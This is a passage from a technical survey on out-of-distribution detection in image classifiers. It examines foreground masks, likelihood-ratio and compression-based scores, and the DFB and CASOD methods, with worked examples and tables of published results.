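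The S-measure compares the structure of a predicted mask with that of a hand-drawn one and equals 1 for a perfect match. One network, SCRN, scores above 0.9 on an older dataset and 0.833 on SOC. In another test, a single network design was trained on 800 images from each of seven datasets in turn. After training on M10K, one of the older datasets, it scored 0.921 on other images from M10K and 0.800 on SOC.

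Training on SOC did not solve the problem, however. The network trained on SOC scored 0.884 on that dataset but averaged 0.775 on the other six, the largest drop of any network. SOC also has its own selection effect. Five people drew boxes around what they found salient, and Fan and colleagues kept an image only if more than three of them closely agreed. A photograph of a cow beside a tractor could easily be excluded, because people might disagree about which is the main object.

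Object size also matters. Fan and colleagues retrained several leading networks on SOC's salient images and found that objects filling more than half the picture were the hardest case. Even the network that did best on these images scored 8.6% below its own average, and one older method based on hand-designed features fell by 40.7%. Close-up photographs are common in classification datasets, so an OOD detector is likely to encounter such objects. Scores were also middling when the object and its surroundings had similar colours, as with a deer in dry grass.

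Some newer methods train on scenes without a target and treat "no foreground" as an explicit output. *SegDis* (2026), which handles both salient and camouflaged objects, first estimates the probability $p$ that a pixel belongs to any foreground, then the probability $\pi_t$ that a foreground pixel is of type $t$. The background gets probability $1-p$ and each type gets $p\,\pi_t$. If $p$ is 0.1 everywhere, any threshold above 0.1 gives an empty mask, unless the map is rescaled before thresholding.

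### Pretrained detectors and segmenters

An object detector marks each object with a box, while a segmenter outlines its pixels. Training either takes a large number of hand-drawn boxes or outlines, but someone else has usually done that work. The results can be very good on familiar objects. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) uses GroundedSAM, which finds objects from a text prompt and then outlines them. On 12,419 ImageNet photographs from 919 categories, its masks had an average intersection over union (IoU) of 0.93 with existing segmentation annotations. IoU is the area two masks share divided by the total area they cover together. The cow mask above with two of the four squares has an IoU of 2/4, or 0.5.

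The prompt, though, was the name of the correct class followed by "foreground objects". For a test photograph, the correct name is unknown, and if the object is a deer, its name isn't on the list of classes. The figure of 0.93 is therefore evidence only about masks for labelled images. The words "foreground objects" are meant to make the mask include distracting objects such as a bucket. This suits the paper's aim of finding out whether CLIP's errors come from the foreground or the background, but a detector meant to judge the cow may do better with the bucket outside the mask.

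A more serious limitation is that a detector with a fixed list of categories may miss objects outside that list. The standard versions of YOLOv5, a widely used detector, learned the 80 categories of a dataset called COCO, which include cow, sheep and horse but not deer. If YOLOv5 labels the deer a horse, the mask may still be fine, since only the name is wrong. If it finds nothing, the deer becomes part of the background.

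Researchers working on self-driving cars encountered this problem early. In *Discriminative out-of-distribution detection for semantic segmentation*, Bevandić, Šegvić and colleagues (2018) point out that a segmenter with a fixed set of classes will inevitably fail on unfamiliar input, often without anybody noticing. According to *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection* (2024), training a segmenter to recognize every possible obstacle is infeasible, so researchers commonly treat obstacle detection as an OOD problem. Using a segmenter for OOD detection is therefore somewhat circular, because the segmenter must itself handle objects it was not trained on.

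The Segment Anything Model (SAM) avoids part of the difficulty of obtaining a mask by outlining regions without naming them. *Objectomaly* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies SAM to road scenes after another method has produced a rough anomaly map, then uses SAM's object outlines to adjust the anomaly scores. SAM can outline a deer, a fence and a bush in the same photograph, but a detector that needs one foreground still has to choose among them.

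### Comparing patches with class names

CLIP's vision transformer also gives each patch its own vector, so a program can compare patches with class names just as it does whole images. *Enhancing Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection via the Refinement of Foreground and Background* (2026) uses an existing rule that treats a training patch as background if the image's true class is not among the $K$ class names most similar to the patch. This method needs one pass through CLIP and no hand-drawn outlines.

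The ranking contains only known classes, so a patch of grass has to be closest to one of the animals. With three classes and $K = 1$, a patch that matched all three equally badly would still count as foreground about a third of the time. Patches also exchange information inside a vision transformer, so the vector for a patch of grass may include information about the cow standing on it. Images with several objects are also a problem. *UNI-OOD*, which scores objects as well as whole images, criticises most detectors built on vision-language models for assuming that each image has a single dominant object.

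### Masks for training images and masks for every image

How much these errors matter depends on when the detector needs the mask. Ding and Pang use masks only to train a network with an extra output for background, and Pei uses them only to train an extra output for unfamiliar images. Both methods start from labelled training images, so they can use the map for the correct class. After training, the network takes in the whole photograph without a mask.

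Mask errors still affect such a network, but only through what it learns. Random errors may partly cancel over thousands of images, but consistent errors will not. For example, if the masks always stop at a cow's neck, the network learns that the cow's body is background.

By contrast, CASOD, the method in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Segmented Images and Cross-View Attention Fusion* (Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu, 2026), needs a mask for every image it scores. It combines the original image with a foreground view and a background view, which a pretrained YOLOv5 pipeline produces for both familiar and unfamiliar images. This segmentation adds a step to every prediction. Training is also slower, at 169 seconds per pass through the data versus 51 for a comparable network with one view, though most of the extra time probably comes from processing three views.

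The table shows what each source of masks has to work with in the two situations.

| Source of the mask | Labelled cow, during training | Unlabelled deer, in use |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | Map for "cow" | Map for whichever class the network picks, possibly driven by grass |
| Salient-object detector | Image only | Image only; works if the deer stands out |
| Detector with fixed categories | Good if "cow" is a category | May find a similar animal or nothing |
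| CLIP patches | Similarity to "cow" | Similarity to known classes only |

There is some direct evidence of this problem for CAM. Ding and Pang compared maps from an ordinary classifier on familiar and unfamiliar images, and found that the classifier often treated the background as foreground in the unfamiliar ones. They give only a handful of examples, not a measured error rate, but the examples fit the mechanism. If the classifier labels a deer as a cow because of the grass, its map for "cow" will highlight the grass, and removing everything else would delete the deer.

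### Checking the masks

The simplest check is to look at a random sample of masks laid over their photographs, perhaps a hundred familiar and a hundred unfamiliar. The unfamiliar sample should include objects outside the segmenter's own categories and some scenes with no object, where the errors above are most likely. Outlining a few dozen objects by hand also makes it possible to compute IoU. The average alone is not enough, because a mean of 0.9 can come from masks that are all fairly good or from nine perfect masks and one that misses the object completely. On a scene with no object, IoU is zero if the mask contains even one pixel, so reporting how often the mask is empty is more useful.

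The second check is to record the share of each image that the mask covers and compare the two groups. Many values near 0 or 1 suggest that the segmenter is missing objects or taking in the whole picture. It also helps to treat this share as an OOD score and compute its AUROC. If the AUROC is far from 50% in either direction, mask size alone separates the test images, and a detector that uses the masks could score well without learning anything about the objects. For example, a segmenter that returns empty masks for textures would make textures easy to flag, but would not help detect a deer that it outlines as a horse.

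The third check is to classify familiar images from each part alone. Accuracy should stay close to normal when the background is blanked out. When the object is blanked out instead, accuracy should fall to about 33% if there are three equally common classes that all live in meadows. Much higher accuracy could mean that the masks leave out legs and ears, or that the background predicts the class, as it does in Waterbirds. Enlarging the masks by a few pixels and repeating the test helps to tell these apart, because accuracy should fall quickly if it came from leftover pieces of the animal. A horse-shaped hole can also reveal the class, but blanking out the whole bounding box prevents this. Low accuracy from the foreground alone is harder to interpret, because the mask may have cut off something important or the network may be reacting to the blank area. It is best to try several fill colours,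 or to retrain briefly on blanked images, before concluding that the mask is wrong.

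## Cancelling the background with a likelihood ratio

A detector can also discount the background without marking which pixels belong to it. The best-known method compares two generative models and needs no masks or class labels.

A generative model learns the distribution of its training images well enough to produce new ones, and many such models can also compute the probability of a given image. This probability is the image's likelihood. PixelCNN++, for example, goes through the pixels in a fixed order and predicts each one from those before it. If $x_d$ is pixel number $d$ and $x_{<d}$ stands for all earlier pixels, the log-likelihood is a sum with one term per pixel:

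$$\log p_\theta(x) = \sum_{d} \log p_\theta(x_d \mid x_{<d})$$

$\theta$ is the model's trained weights. Three pixels that the model predicted with probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1 contribute −0.69, −0.11 and −2.30 to $\log p_\theta(x)$, or −3.10 in total. Training raises the likelihood of the training images, and since the probabilities of all possible images add up to one, it must lower the likelihood of some others. $-\log p_\theta(x)$ therefore seems a natural OOD score.

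### Why a digit can look more familiar than a shirt

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained PixelCNN++ on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes, shoes and bags, and tested whether its likelihoods could separate those pictures from the handwritten digits of MNIST. The AUROC was 8.9%, far below the 50% expected by chance, so the model gave a random digit a higher likelihood than a random Fashion-MNIST picture about 91% of the time. Encoding took an average of 2.92 bits per pixel for Fashion-MNIST and 1.64 for the digits. Over 784 pixels, the difference is about 1,000 bits, or a likelihood ratio of roughly $2^{1000}$ in favour of the digit.

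The black surroundings explain much of this. A black pixel surrounded by other black pixels is easy to predict, so it barely lowers the log-likelihood, and pictures of digits have more black pixels than pictures of clothes. The share of black pixels had a correlation of 0.85 with the log-likelihood. The pictures with the highest likelihood were mostly sandals among the clothes and 1s among the digits.

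Ren and colleagues first worked on this problem with bacterial DNA, where the likelihood of a sequence depended heavily on its proportion of the letters G and C. Quite different bacteria can have the same proportion. Ren and colleagues regard both this proportion and the black pixels as "background".

### The derivation and its approximations

The method treats each pixel as either background or "semantic", meaning that it belongs to the object. Call the two groups $x_B$ and $x_S$. If they are independent, the likelihood is a product:

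$$p(x) = p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$$

The second factor alone would be more useful for detection, but nobody has marked which pixels it covers. Ren and colleagues therefore train a second model, with weights $\theta_0$, on copies of the training images to which they have added random noise. The right amount of noise should destroy the structure of the objects and leave the general statistics of the background. Subtracting the second log-likelihood from the first gives the log-likelihood ratio:

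$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \big[\log p_\theta(x_B) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x_B)\big] + \big[\log p_\theta(x_S) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x_S)\big]$$

If both models predict the background equally well, the first bracket is close to zero, which leaves

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) \approx \log p_\theta(x_S) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x_S)$$

A low ratio means an unfamiliar image, so the OOD score is $-\mathrm{LLR}(x)$.

The cancellation relies on several approximations. Every pixel has to belong wholly to either the object or the background, and the two have to be independent, but cows and meadows, for example, are not. Both models must assign the background the same probability. They must assign different probabilities to familiar objects, because a second model that still predicted shirts well would cancel the shirts too. Even if all of this holds, the result measures how much better the first model predicts the object than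 a model trained on noisy images does, not the likelihood of the object itself.

For PixelCNN++, the split does not require independence, because the log-likelihood is a sum over pixels and its terms can be grouped in any way. But each term depends on all earlier pixels, so the model predicts the black area to the right of a sleeve partly from the sleeve. The background therefore cancels only if the two models assign the same probabilities to those black pixels given the earlier pixels, including the sleeve.

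In an invented example with 784 pixels, both models assign each background pixel a log-likelihood of −0.1. The main model assigns −2 to each pixel of a familiar object and −4 to each pixel of an unfamiliar one, while the background model assigns −3.5 to each pixel of either object.

| | Familiar image | Unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|
| Background, either model | 600 × −0.1 = −60 | 700 × −0.1 = −70 |
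| Object, main model | 184 × −2 = −368 | 84 × −4 = −336 |
| Total, main model | −428 | −406 |
| Object, background model | 184 × −3.5 = −644 | 84 × −3.5 = −294 |
| Total, background model | −704 | −364 |
| Log-likelihood ratio | 276 | −42 |

The unfamiliar image has a higher log-likelihood than the familiar one, −406 against −428. The log-likelihood ratio reverses the order because each familiar object pixel adds 1.5 to it, each unfamiliar object pixel subtracts 0.5, and the background adds nothing.

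The ratio is a sum over pixels, so it still depends on the object's size. A familiar object of only 20 pixels would have a ratio of 30 instead of 276. The ratio also depends on how well the background cancels. If the background model gave background pixels −0.5 instead of −0.1, each would add 0.4, and the ratios would become 516 and 238. The familiar image would still have the higher ratio, but the unfamiliar image's ratio would now be positive entirely because of its background.

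Something similar could happen with the deer in the meadow. Random noise falls on the grass as well as on the cows, and it can destroy the grass's fine texture. The second model would then predict grass less well than the first, so the meadow would make the deer look more familiar. A plain black background largely avoids this problem.

### Results and the choice of noise

To make the noisy copies, Ren and colleagues replace each pixel, with probability $\mu$, by a random value from 0 to 255. At $\mu = 0.3$ this affects about 235 of the 784 pixels. They can also add a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights, which makes the second model less able to memorise detail.

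On clothing against digits, the ratio raised AUROC from 8.9% to 97.3% with noise alone and to 99.4% with both noise and the penalty, averaged over ten runs. The other pair used CIFAR-10, small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, as the familiar set and the house numbers of SVHN as the unfamiliar one. There, AUROC rose from 9.5% to 93.1% with noise alone, and adding the penalty made no difference. The softmax score of an ordinary classifier reached 73.4% on the first pair and 91.0% on the second. The ratio's gain over the classifier on the second pair is within the run-to-run uncertainty, but the ratio doesn't need labels.

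A classifier trained to tell clean images from noisy ones did no better than chance on either pair, with AUROCs of 45.5% and 50.8%. Training on noisy images is therefore not enough to detect unfamiliar ones, and the likelihood ratio must gain something from modelling the images.

Since both models give one term per pixel, the paper can also map how much each pixel contributes to each score. In maps of 16 clothing pictures and 16 digits, the background dominates the likelihood, while the ratio depends mostly on the pixels of the clothes and digits. Maps for CIFAR-10 photographs with very high likelihoods show a similar pattern. The maps suggest that the cancellation works roughly as intended, but this evidence comes from inspecting a few pictures by eye. The clothes with the lowest ratios were unusual designs, such as striped dresses and sandals with high straps, so a detector using the ratio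 would probably raise false alarms on them.

Choosing $\mu$ and $\lambda$ requires some unfamiliar images, and using the test images would be cheating. For the clothing model, Ren and colleagues used NotMNIST, a set of letters, and tried three values of each setting. In the run they report in detail, AUROC on the letters ranged from 35.8% to 79.8%, and six of the nine combinations were worse than chance. The best combination, $\mu = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 100$, scored 99.6% on the digits. For CIFAR-10, they tuned on grey versions of its photographs and chose $\mu = 0.1$ in most runs.

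They also tried tuning without real unfamiliar images, using clothing pictures with 2% of the pixels randomised. This selected $\mu = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 100$, which gave 95.8% on the digits. They conclude that the settings are easy to tune. But the same combination had scored only 41.4% on the letters, so it would have been a bad choice for a user who expected letters.

### Background or simplicity?

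In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) object that the ratio has two settings to tune and works only if both models capture the background equally well. They propose instead that the original failure occurs because simple images get high likelihoods whatever they show.

Their clearest test starts with images of random noise. They averaged the pixels in larger and larger blocks until each image was a single flat colour, and measured the likelihood under Glow, another generative model, trained on CIFAR-10. The likelihood rose as the images became simpler. None of these images has an object or a background, so the background cannot explain the rise. Across a dozen datasets, the log-likelihood under models trained on CIFAR-10 had a correlation of −0.90 to −0.96 with the size of the image after lossless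 compression. For digits on black, the background and simplicity explanations largely overlap, since a big black area also makes the picture simple, but simplicity explains more cases.

There is a mathematical reason to expect this, which Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, take from earlier work. If $Q$ is the distribution of some set of images, their average cost under the model is

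$$-\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\big[\log p_\theta(x)\big] = H(Q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

The entropy $H(Q)$ measures how varied and unpredictable the images themselves are. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of extra bits needed to encode them with a model of something else. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, the familiar photographs needed 3.20 bits per pixel value and the house numbers 2.15. If the house numbers had an entropy of 1 bit, for example, the mismatch added 1.15 bits, which was not enough to make up for their simplicity.

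Serrà and colleagues correct for simplicity by subtracting the compressed size $L(x)$ from the model's cost, with both in bits per pixel value:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p_\theta(x) - L(x)$$

Suppose a familiar photograph takes 3 bits under the model and 5 with the compressor, while a house number takes 2 and 3. Subtracting the compressor's bits from the model's gives scores of −2 and −1, so the house number is now the more unfamiliar image. This is also a likelihood ratio, because any compressor implies a probability for each image, with shorter files for more probable images. The compressor replaces the model trained on noise and needs no training.

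With PixelCNN++ and the modern compressor FLIF, AUROC on CIFAR-10 against house numbers rose from 8.3% to 92.9%, about the same as with Ren and colleagues' ratio. The choice of compressor can matter a great deal, although the paper calls the score parameter-free. For Glow trained on clothing and tested on digits, AUROC was 99.7% with FLIF, 84.1% with PNG and 49.3% with JPEG2000.

Neither correction helps much when the familiar and unfamiliar images are about equally complex. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs are similar to CIFAR-10's but mostly show different objects, the compression score improved PixelCNN++ only from 52.6% to 53.5%. A few classes overlap, which makes the test somewhat unfair, but of all these tests it is the most similar to telling a deer from a cow.

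### Unfamiliar images that random noise does not prepare for

In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021), Choi, Yoon and colleagues tested the noise-based ratio on a wider range of unfamiliar images. They used Glow and a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses each image into a short code and reconstructs it. For each model, they picked the settings that did best on MNIST digits. With the VAE trained on CIFAR-10, the ratio raised AUROC on digits from about 0% to 82.5%. But it lowered AUROC from 8.1% to 5.0% on house numbers and from 27.7% to 22.3% on flat colours. With Glow, AUROC on digits was only 0.2%, even with the settings chosen for digits.

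They then changed the brightness of CelebA's celebrity faces, a set unfamiliar to the model, because adding noise or blur leaves overall brightness about the same. With a background model trained on noisy images, AUROC was 1.0% for faces at a fifth of their normal brightness, 33.3% at normal brightness and 87.0% at 1.8 times normal. With one trained on blurred images, AUROC instead fell as brightness increased, from 94.1% to 45.8% to 0.4%. The faces were the same throughout, so the scores must depend heavily on something other than what the picture shows.

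These results do not directly contradict the original ones, which came from PixelCNN++, a different kind of model with its own tuning. However, they show that a background model cancels only the properties that its noise preserves. On house numbers, replacing random noise with blur raised the VAE's AUROC from 5.0% to 94.7%, but a user would have to know in advance which to use.

### Likelihood methods since 2024

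Later comparisons also tested the reverse direction, with simple images as the familiar set. Plain likelihood usually works in that direction, so earlier papers often left it untested. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) found that the ratio made detection worse in all four such tests in their main comparison. They suggest that the corrections "overfit" to the well-known failures. Kim and Yoon's figures for a likelihood ratio also include large drops in detection performance.

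The table gives AUROC as a percentage, first for plain likelihood and then for the ratio. The results in different columns come from different generative models, so they are not repeats of one experiment.

| Familiar / unfamiliar | Ren and colleagues | Choi and colleagues, VAE | Kamkari and colleagues | Kim and Yoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing / digits | 8.9 → 99.4 | 16.1 → 84.4 | 7.3 → 66.6 | 88.0 → 97.2 |
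| CIFAR-10 / house numbers | 9.5 → 93.0 | 8.1 → 5.0 | 6.3 → 29.9 | 2.6 → 85.1 |
| Digits / clothing | – | – | 100.0 → 94.4 | 97.9 → 8.7 |
| House numbers / CIFAR-10 | – | – | 98.7 → 30.2 | 99.7 → 96.4 |

The ratio usually helps in the first two rows and always hurts in the last two, by 3 to 89 points. Users therefore can't rely on it unless they know whether the unfamiliar images will be simpler or more complex than the familiar ones. The compression score also lowered AUROC in the last row of Kamkari and colleagues' tests, from 98.7% to 77.1%, because subtracting a large compressed size makes a complex photograph look more familiar.

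The background explanation leaves open why a model of CIFAR-10 never generates house numbers, even though it assigns them such high likelihoods. Kamkari and colleagues' answer is that, for models such as Glow, likelihood is a density, and a high density over a tiny region adds up to very little probability. A density of 10 over a width of 0.001 gives a probability of 0.01, while a density of 1 over a width of 0.99 gives 0.99. Simple images vary in fewer independent ways, so they can occupy such a thin region.

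Their detector accepts an image only if its likelihood is high and the model's density around it extends in many directions. It scored 93.6% on CIFAR-10 against house numbers and still scored 98.7% in the reverse direction. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they assume the best pair of thresholds at each error rate, which a user could not find without examples of unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-10 against faces, the detector scored only 65.5%.

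In *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in diffusion models, a newer kind of generative model. They also note that a density depends on how the image is encoded. Rewriting CIFAR-10 photographs from red, green and blue values into hue, saturation and brightness changed the negative log-likelihood by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per value, depending on the photograph. The average gap between CIFAR-10 and house numbers in an earlier experiment was only 1.07 bits. In theory a likelihood ratio avoids this, because the change of encoding affects both likelihoods equally. But Ren and colleagues' noise brings the dependence back, because a colour drawn uniformly in one encoding is not uniform in the other. Dauncey and colleagues instead measure how strongly an image would change the model's weights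 if training continued on it.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Resultant* (2024) calls the failure unresolved and notes that complexity cannot explain cases where familiar and unfamiliar images are equally complex. Kim and Yoon attribute the failure mainly to entropy, and one of their experiments supports this. They used the features of a pretrained classifier to measure how similar each test image was to the training images, and added more noise to the less similar ones. The likelihood of the noisy image then separated familiar from unfamiliar images well, and so did the likelihood of the noise alone. On CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the AUROC was 99.2% with the image and 99.4% without it. Using the similarity to the training images directly as the score gave 99.5%.

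## Scoring foreground and background together

The background can also be evidence that an image is out of distribution, though a likelihood ratio is designed to cancel it out. A detector could flag a photograph of bare brick just because it contains no cow, sheep or horse. Ding and Pang's method, DFB, adds a score for the object to a score for the background. CASOD gives a network separate pictures of the object and the background, and the network learns how to combine them.

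### How DFB gets a background score

DFB (disentangling foreground and background) starts with an ordinary $K$-class classifier. Ding and Pang used BiT-M, a ResNet variant pretrained on the roughly 21,000 classes of ImageNet-21K, and fine-tuned it on the in-distribution images, either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They then thresholded the classifier's class activation maps at 0.5 to get a rough foreground mask for each training image.

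These masks serve as labels for a second network, which starts from the same BiT-M weights and assigns every pixel to one of $K+1$ classes, the original $K$ classes plus "background". Foreground pixels take the label of their image. In the nine-square cow photograph, the two squares of cow that the mask missed would therefore be labeled "background".

To label pixels, the network enlarges its coarse grid of features to the size of the image and applies the same linear layer at every position. After training, Ding and Pang replace the enlargement with average pooling, which turns the pixel classifier into an image classifier. Neither operation has any weights, so the swap needs no further training. If $w_b$ holds the weights of the background class, $f_{ij}$ is the feature vector at position $(i,j)$ and there are $N$ positions, the background logit of the whole image is

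$$S_b(x) = w_b^\top \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\Big) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} w_b^\top f_{ij}$$

apart from a constant. Ding and Pang call the conversion lossless, which is true of the weights. It was less certain that the averaged logits would classify images well, because training only ever compared labels and predictions pixel by pixel. In the event, accuracy barely moved, from 97.25% to 97.13% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.94% to 86.17% on CIFAR-100.

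The second form of the equation shows that $S_b$ depends on area. Suppose every square of grass has a background logit of 10 and every square of cow has −2. If the cow fills four of nine squares, $S_b$ is (5 × 10 − 4 × 2) / 9 ≈ 4.7. If the photographer steps back until the cow fills one square, $S_b$ rises to about 8.7, and an empty field gives 10.

The background class was trained on the surroundings of familiar objects, so a high background logit means that much of the image looks like those surroundings, or at least unlike any known object. It does not mean that the surroundings are strange. For the cow on the beach, training did not determine what the background logit should be for sand. If sand produced a low logit, the score would fall for a deer on the beach as well, making the deer harder to detect.

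### Adding the two scores

DFB takes any existing score $S_h$ that works on the first $K$ logits and adds the background logit, divided by a constant $T$ that Ding and Pang set to 2.5:

$$S(x) = S_h(x) + \frac{S_b(x)}{T}$$

The sum works only if both terms rise as an image becomes more unfamiliar, and many published scores fall instead. The deer photograph from the start had logits of 4, 1 and 0, so its energy is −4.07. With a background logit of 3, the sum is −4.07 + 1.2 = −2.87. Without the minus sign in the energy, the sum would be 4.07 + 1.2 = 5.27, and the picture would appear more unfamiliar the more firmly the network recognised a cow. For the same reason, the softmax term must be one minus the largest probability.

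Softmax scores raise a second problem because they lie between 0 and 1, while a logit has no upper limit and could swamp them. For these scores DFB uses the logarithm of the background logit:

$$S(x) = S_h(x) + \frac{\ln S_b(x)}{T}$$

Raising the background logit from 2 to 10 now adds 0.64 to the score instead of 3.2. The logarithm is undefined when the logit is zero or negative, so a program needs a rule for such images, such as a small positive minimum for the logit.

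An invented example shows how the plain sum behaves with $T = 2.5$ and a threshold of 4.

| Image | Foreground score | Background logit | Sum | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar object | 1 | 3 | 2.2 | Accepted |
| Unknown animal | 4 | 2 | 4.8 | Flagged |
| Bare texture | 2 | 10 | 6.0 | Flagged |
| Small familiar object in a wide scene | 1 | 8 | 4.2 | Flagged, wrongly |

The sum handles the first three images better than either score alone. The background logit ranks the unknown animal below the familiar object. The foreground score puts the texture only one point above the familiar object, while the sum puts it 3.8 points above.

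The last row is a false alarm caused by the object's small size. A threshold of 4.5 would fix it, but the small familiar object and the unknown animal score only 0.6 apart. This gap depends on $T$. Below $T = 2$, the small familiar object scores higher than the unknown animal, so no threshold can accept the object and flag the animal. The example may even understate the problem, because it keeps the foreground score at 1. Average pooling also dilutes the class logits when the object shrinks, so an energy score would usually rise along with the background logit.

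Scores can limit the effect of background area. *Background Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses a CLIP score that compares each patch with both the known class names and a background term, so a patch that resembles the background gets a lower class value. The score averages only the highest patch values, then adds the whole-image MCM score. If the cow covers enough patches to supply all of those highest values, more grass around it has little effect on the average, but can still affect the whole-image score.

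### What the background term contributes

With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, Ding and Pang tested the background logit alone as well as the sums. Their FPR95 figures, in per cent, are:

| Unfamiliar images | Energy | ViM | Background alone | Energy + background | ViM + background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.34 | 59.13 | 89.24 | 54.02 | 60.88 |
| SVHN house numbers | 36.76 | 10.23 | 26.61 | 24.78 | 7.58 |
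| Places scenes | 74.75 | 49.38 | 26.55 | 48.87 | 20.93 |
| Textures | 39.17 | 2.45 | 0.53 | 7.11 | 0.16 |
| Average | 53.75 | 30.30 | 35.73 | 33.70 | 22.39 |

The background logit catches nearly every texture, as expected of a score that measures how little of a known object an image contains. On CIFAR-10, the test most like the deer in the meadow, its FPR95 is 89.24%, not much better than the 95% that random scoring would give. Both CIFAR sets come from the same larger collection of photographs, so their backgrounds are alike, and the unfamiliar CIFAR-10 images also contain an object.

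Averaged over the four sets, energy plus background is 20 points better than energy but only two points better than the background logit alone. On scenes and textures, adding energy to the background logit makes the results considerably worse. The paper's statement that the combined versions outperform the separate scores across the datasets therefore holds for ViM, except in the CIFAR-10 row, but not for energy. The pattern is similar when CIFAR-10 is the familiar set. The background logit alone beats energy plus background on house numbers, scenes and textures, but does worse on CIFAR-100 (38.16% against 19.90%).

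This comparison lacks a control. The energy column comes from the original classifier, while the combined column takes its energy from the network trained with masks, so the difference between them includes any effect of the new training. That effect could be substantial, because on CIFAR-10 the combination improved on energy alone by ten points even though the added score was barely better than chance. The two scores may make different mistakes, or the pixel labels may have given the network better class logits. Computing energy on the new network without the background term would distinguish these explanations.

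The ViM result on CIFAR-10 is the clearest case where the sum hurts detection, though only slightly. FPR95 rose from 59.13% to 60.88%, while AUROC barely changed, from 85.72% to 85.74%. Ding and Pang attribute such losses to the default value of $T$. When they increased $T$, which gives the background less weight, detection of CIFAR-10 images improved but detection of scenes got worse. They chose 2.5 as a reasonable compromise and report that changing $T$ generally did not push the overall results below those of the original scores. But they justify this choice with the same kinds of unfamiliar images that they test on. A user who expects deer would want a larger $T$ than one who expects brick walls, and many users will not know which to expect.

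The value of the success on textures and scenes depends on the same question. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026), which covers detectors that evaluate one box at a time, points out that the familiar and unfamiliar images in its standard benchmark come from different datasets, so a score computed from the whole image can separate them without using the object. Its criterion is that a score should have an AUROC of 50% on boxes with no object in them. A background score like DFB's would probably fail this requirement. That failure is harmless for a user who wants to reject empty scenes, but it means that a good result on Places is weak evidence of how well the method detects unknown animals.

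These figures may hardly reflect the reverse error, a false alarm on a small familiar object, because CIFAR photographs measure 32 × 32 pixels and usually show one fairly large object. The familiar test images therefore probably include few wide scenes. Ding and Pang also tested DFB on ImageNet, with 200 to 1,000 familiar classes. It beat energy on all four unfamiliar sets, and both methods got worse as the number of classes grew. These results are more encouraging, but Ding and Pang don't break them down by object size.

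### Do better masks help DFB?

Ding and Pang conclude from a comparison of CAM and Grad-CAM that mask quality has a minimal effect. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, CAM gave an average AUROC of 91.10% and Grad-CAM gave 90.84%. CAM was 1.7 points better on CIFAR-10, and Grad-CAM was 1.6 points better on scenes.

CAM and Grad-CAM produce masks that are too similar to settle the matter. In a network that ends in average pooling and a linear layer, as this kind of classifier does, the gradient of class $c$'s logit with respect to feature $k$ is $w_{ck}/N$ at every position, where $w_{ck}$ is the weight CAM gives that feature. Grad-CAM computed on the last layer therefore uses CAM's weights divided by a constant, which disappears when the map is rescaled, so both maps would miss the same parts of an object. Any remaining difference comes from details such as how the program handles negative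 values.

A more informative experiment would compare CAM masks with both hand-drawn outlines and random shapes of the same size. If random shapes did nearly as well, the background class could be learning from something other than the background. DFB might still tolerate poor masks better than methods that need a mask for every image they score.

### CASOD: three views of each image

A fixed sum gives the background the same influence on every image. CASOD, from *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Segmented Images and Cross-View Attention Fusion*, instead learns how to combine the original image with two views that YOLOv5 cuts from it, one of the foreground and one of the background. During training, all three get the same random crops and flips, so a given patch shows the same part of the scene in each.

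Each view passes through a vision transformer, which produces 197 vectors of 768 numbers, one for each of 196 patches and one that summarises the view. The transformer's weights stay frozen. The original, the foreground and the background each have their own set of adapters, which are small trainable additions to the frozen weights. An adapter of rank 16 adds the product of two thin matrices to a 768 × 768 weight matrix, so it has 24,576 trainable numbers instead of 589,824.

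Cross-view attention then mixes the views in pairs. For each vector in one view, the network computes how well it matches every vector in the other, turns the matches into weights with a softmax, and takes the weighted average. If the patch with the cow's head has match values of 2, 0 and 0 with three foreground patches, the weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, and the result consists mostly of the first patch. Each module does this in both directions and adds the two sets of weights:

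$$A = \mathrm{softmax}(Q_1 K_2^\top) + \mathrm{softmax}(Q_2 K_1^\top)$$

Here $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the queries, which are learned transformations of the two views, and $K_1$ and $K_2$ are the keys, the learned transformations they are matched against. Two stacked blocks of such modules combine the views into a single summary vector. The last step computes the Mahalanobis distance from that vector to the nearest class mean.

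A simpler design would put the vectors of all three views into one list and apply ordinary self-attention. Politowicz and colleagues tried this and found it worse. They argue that an important patch loses weight because the list has three times as many vectors. That argument alone does not explain the result. In the example above, pooling two identical views would cut the head's weight from 0.79 to 0.39, but the head would appear twice, so its two copies together would still have a weight of 0.79.

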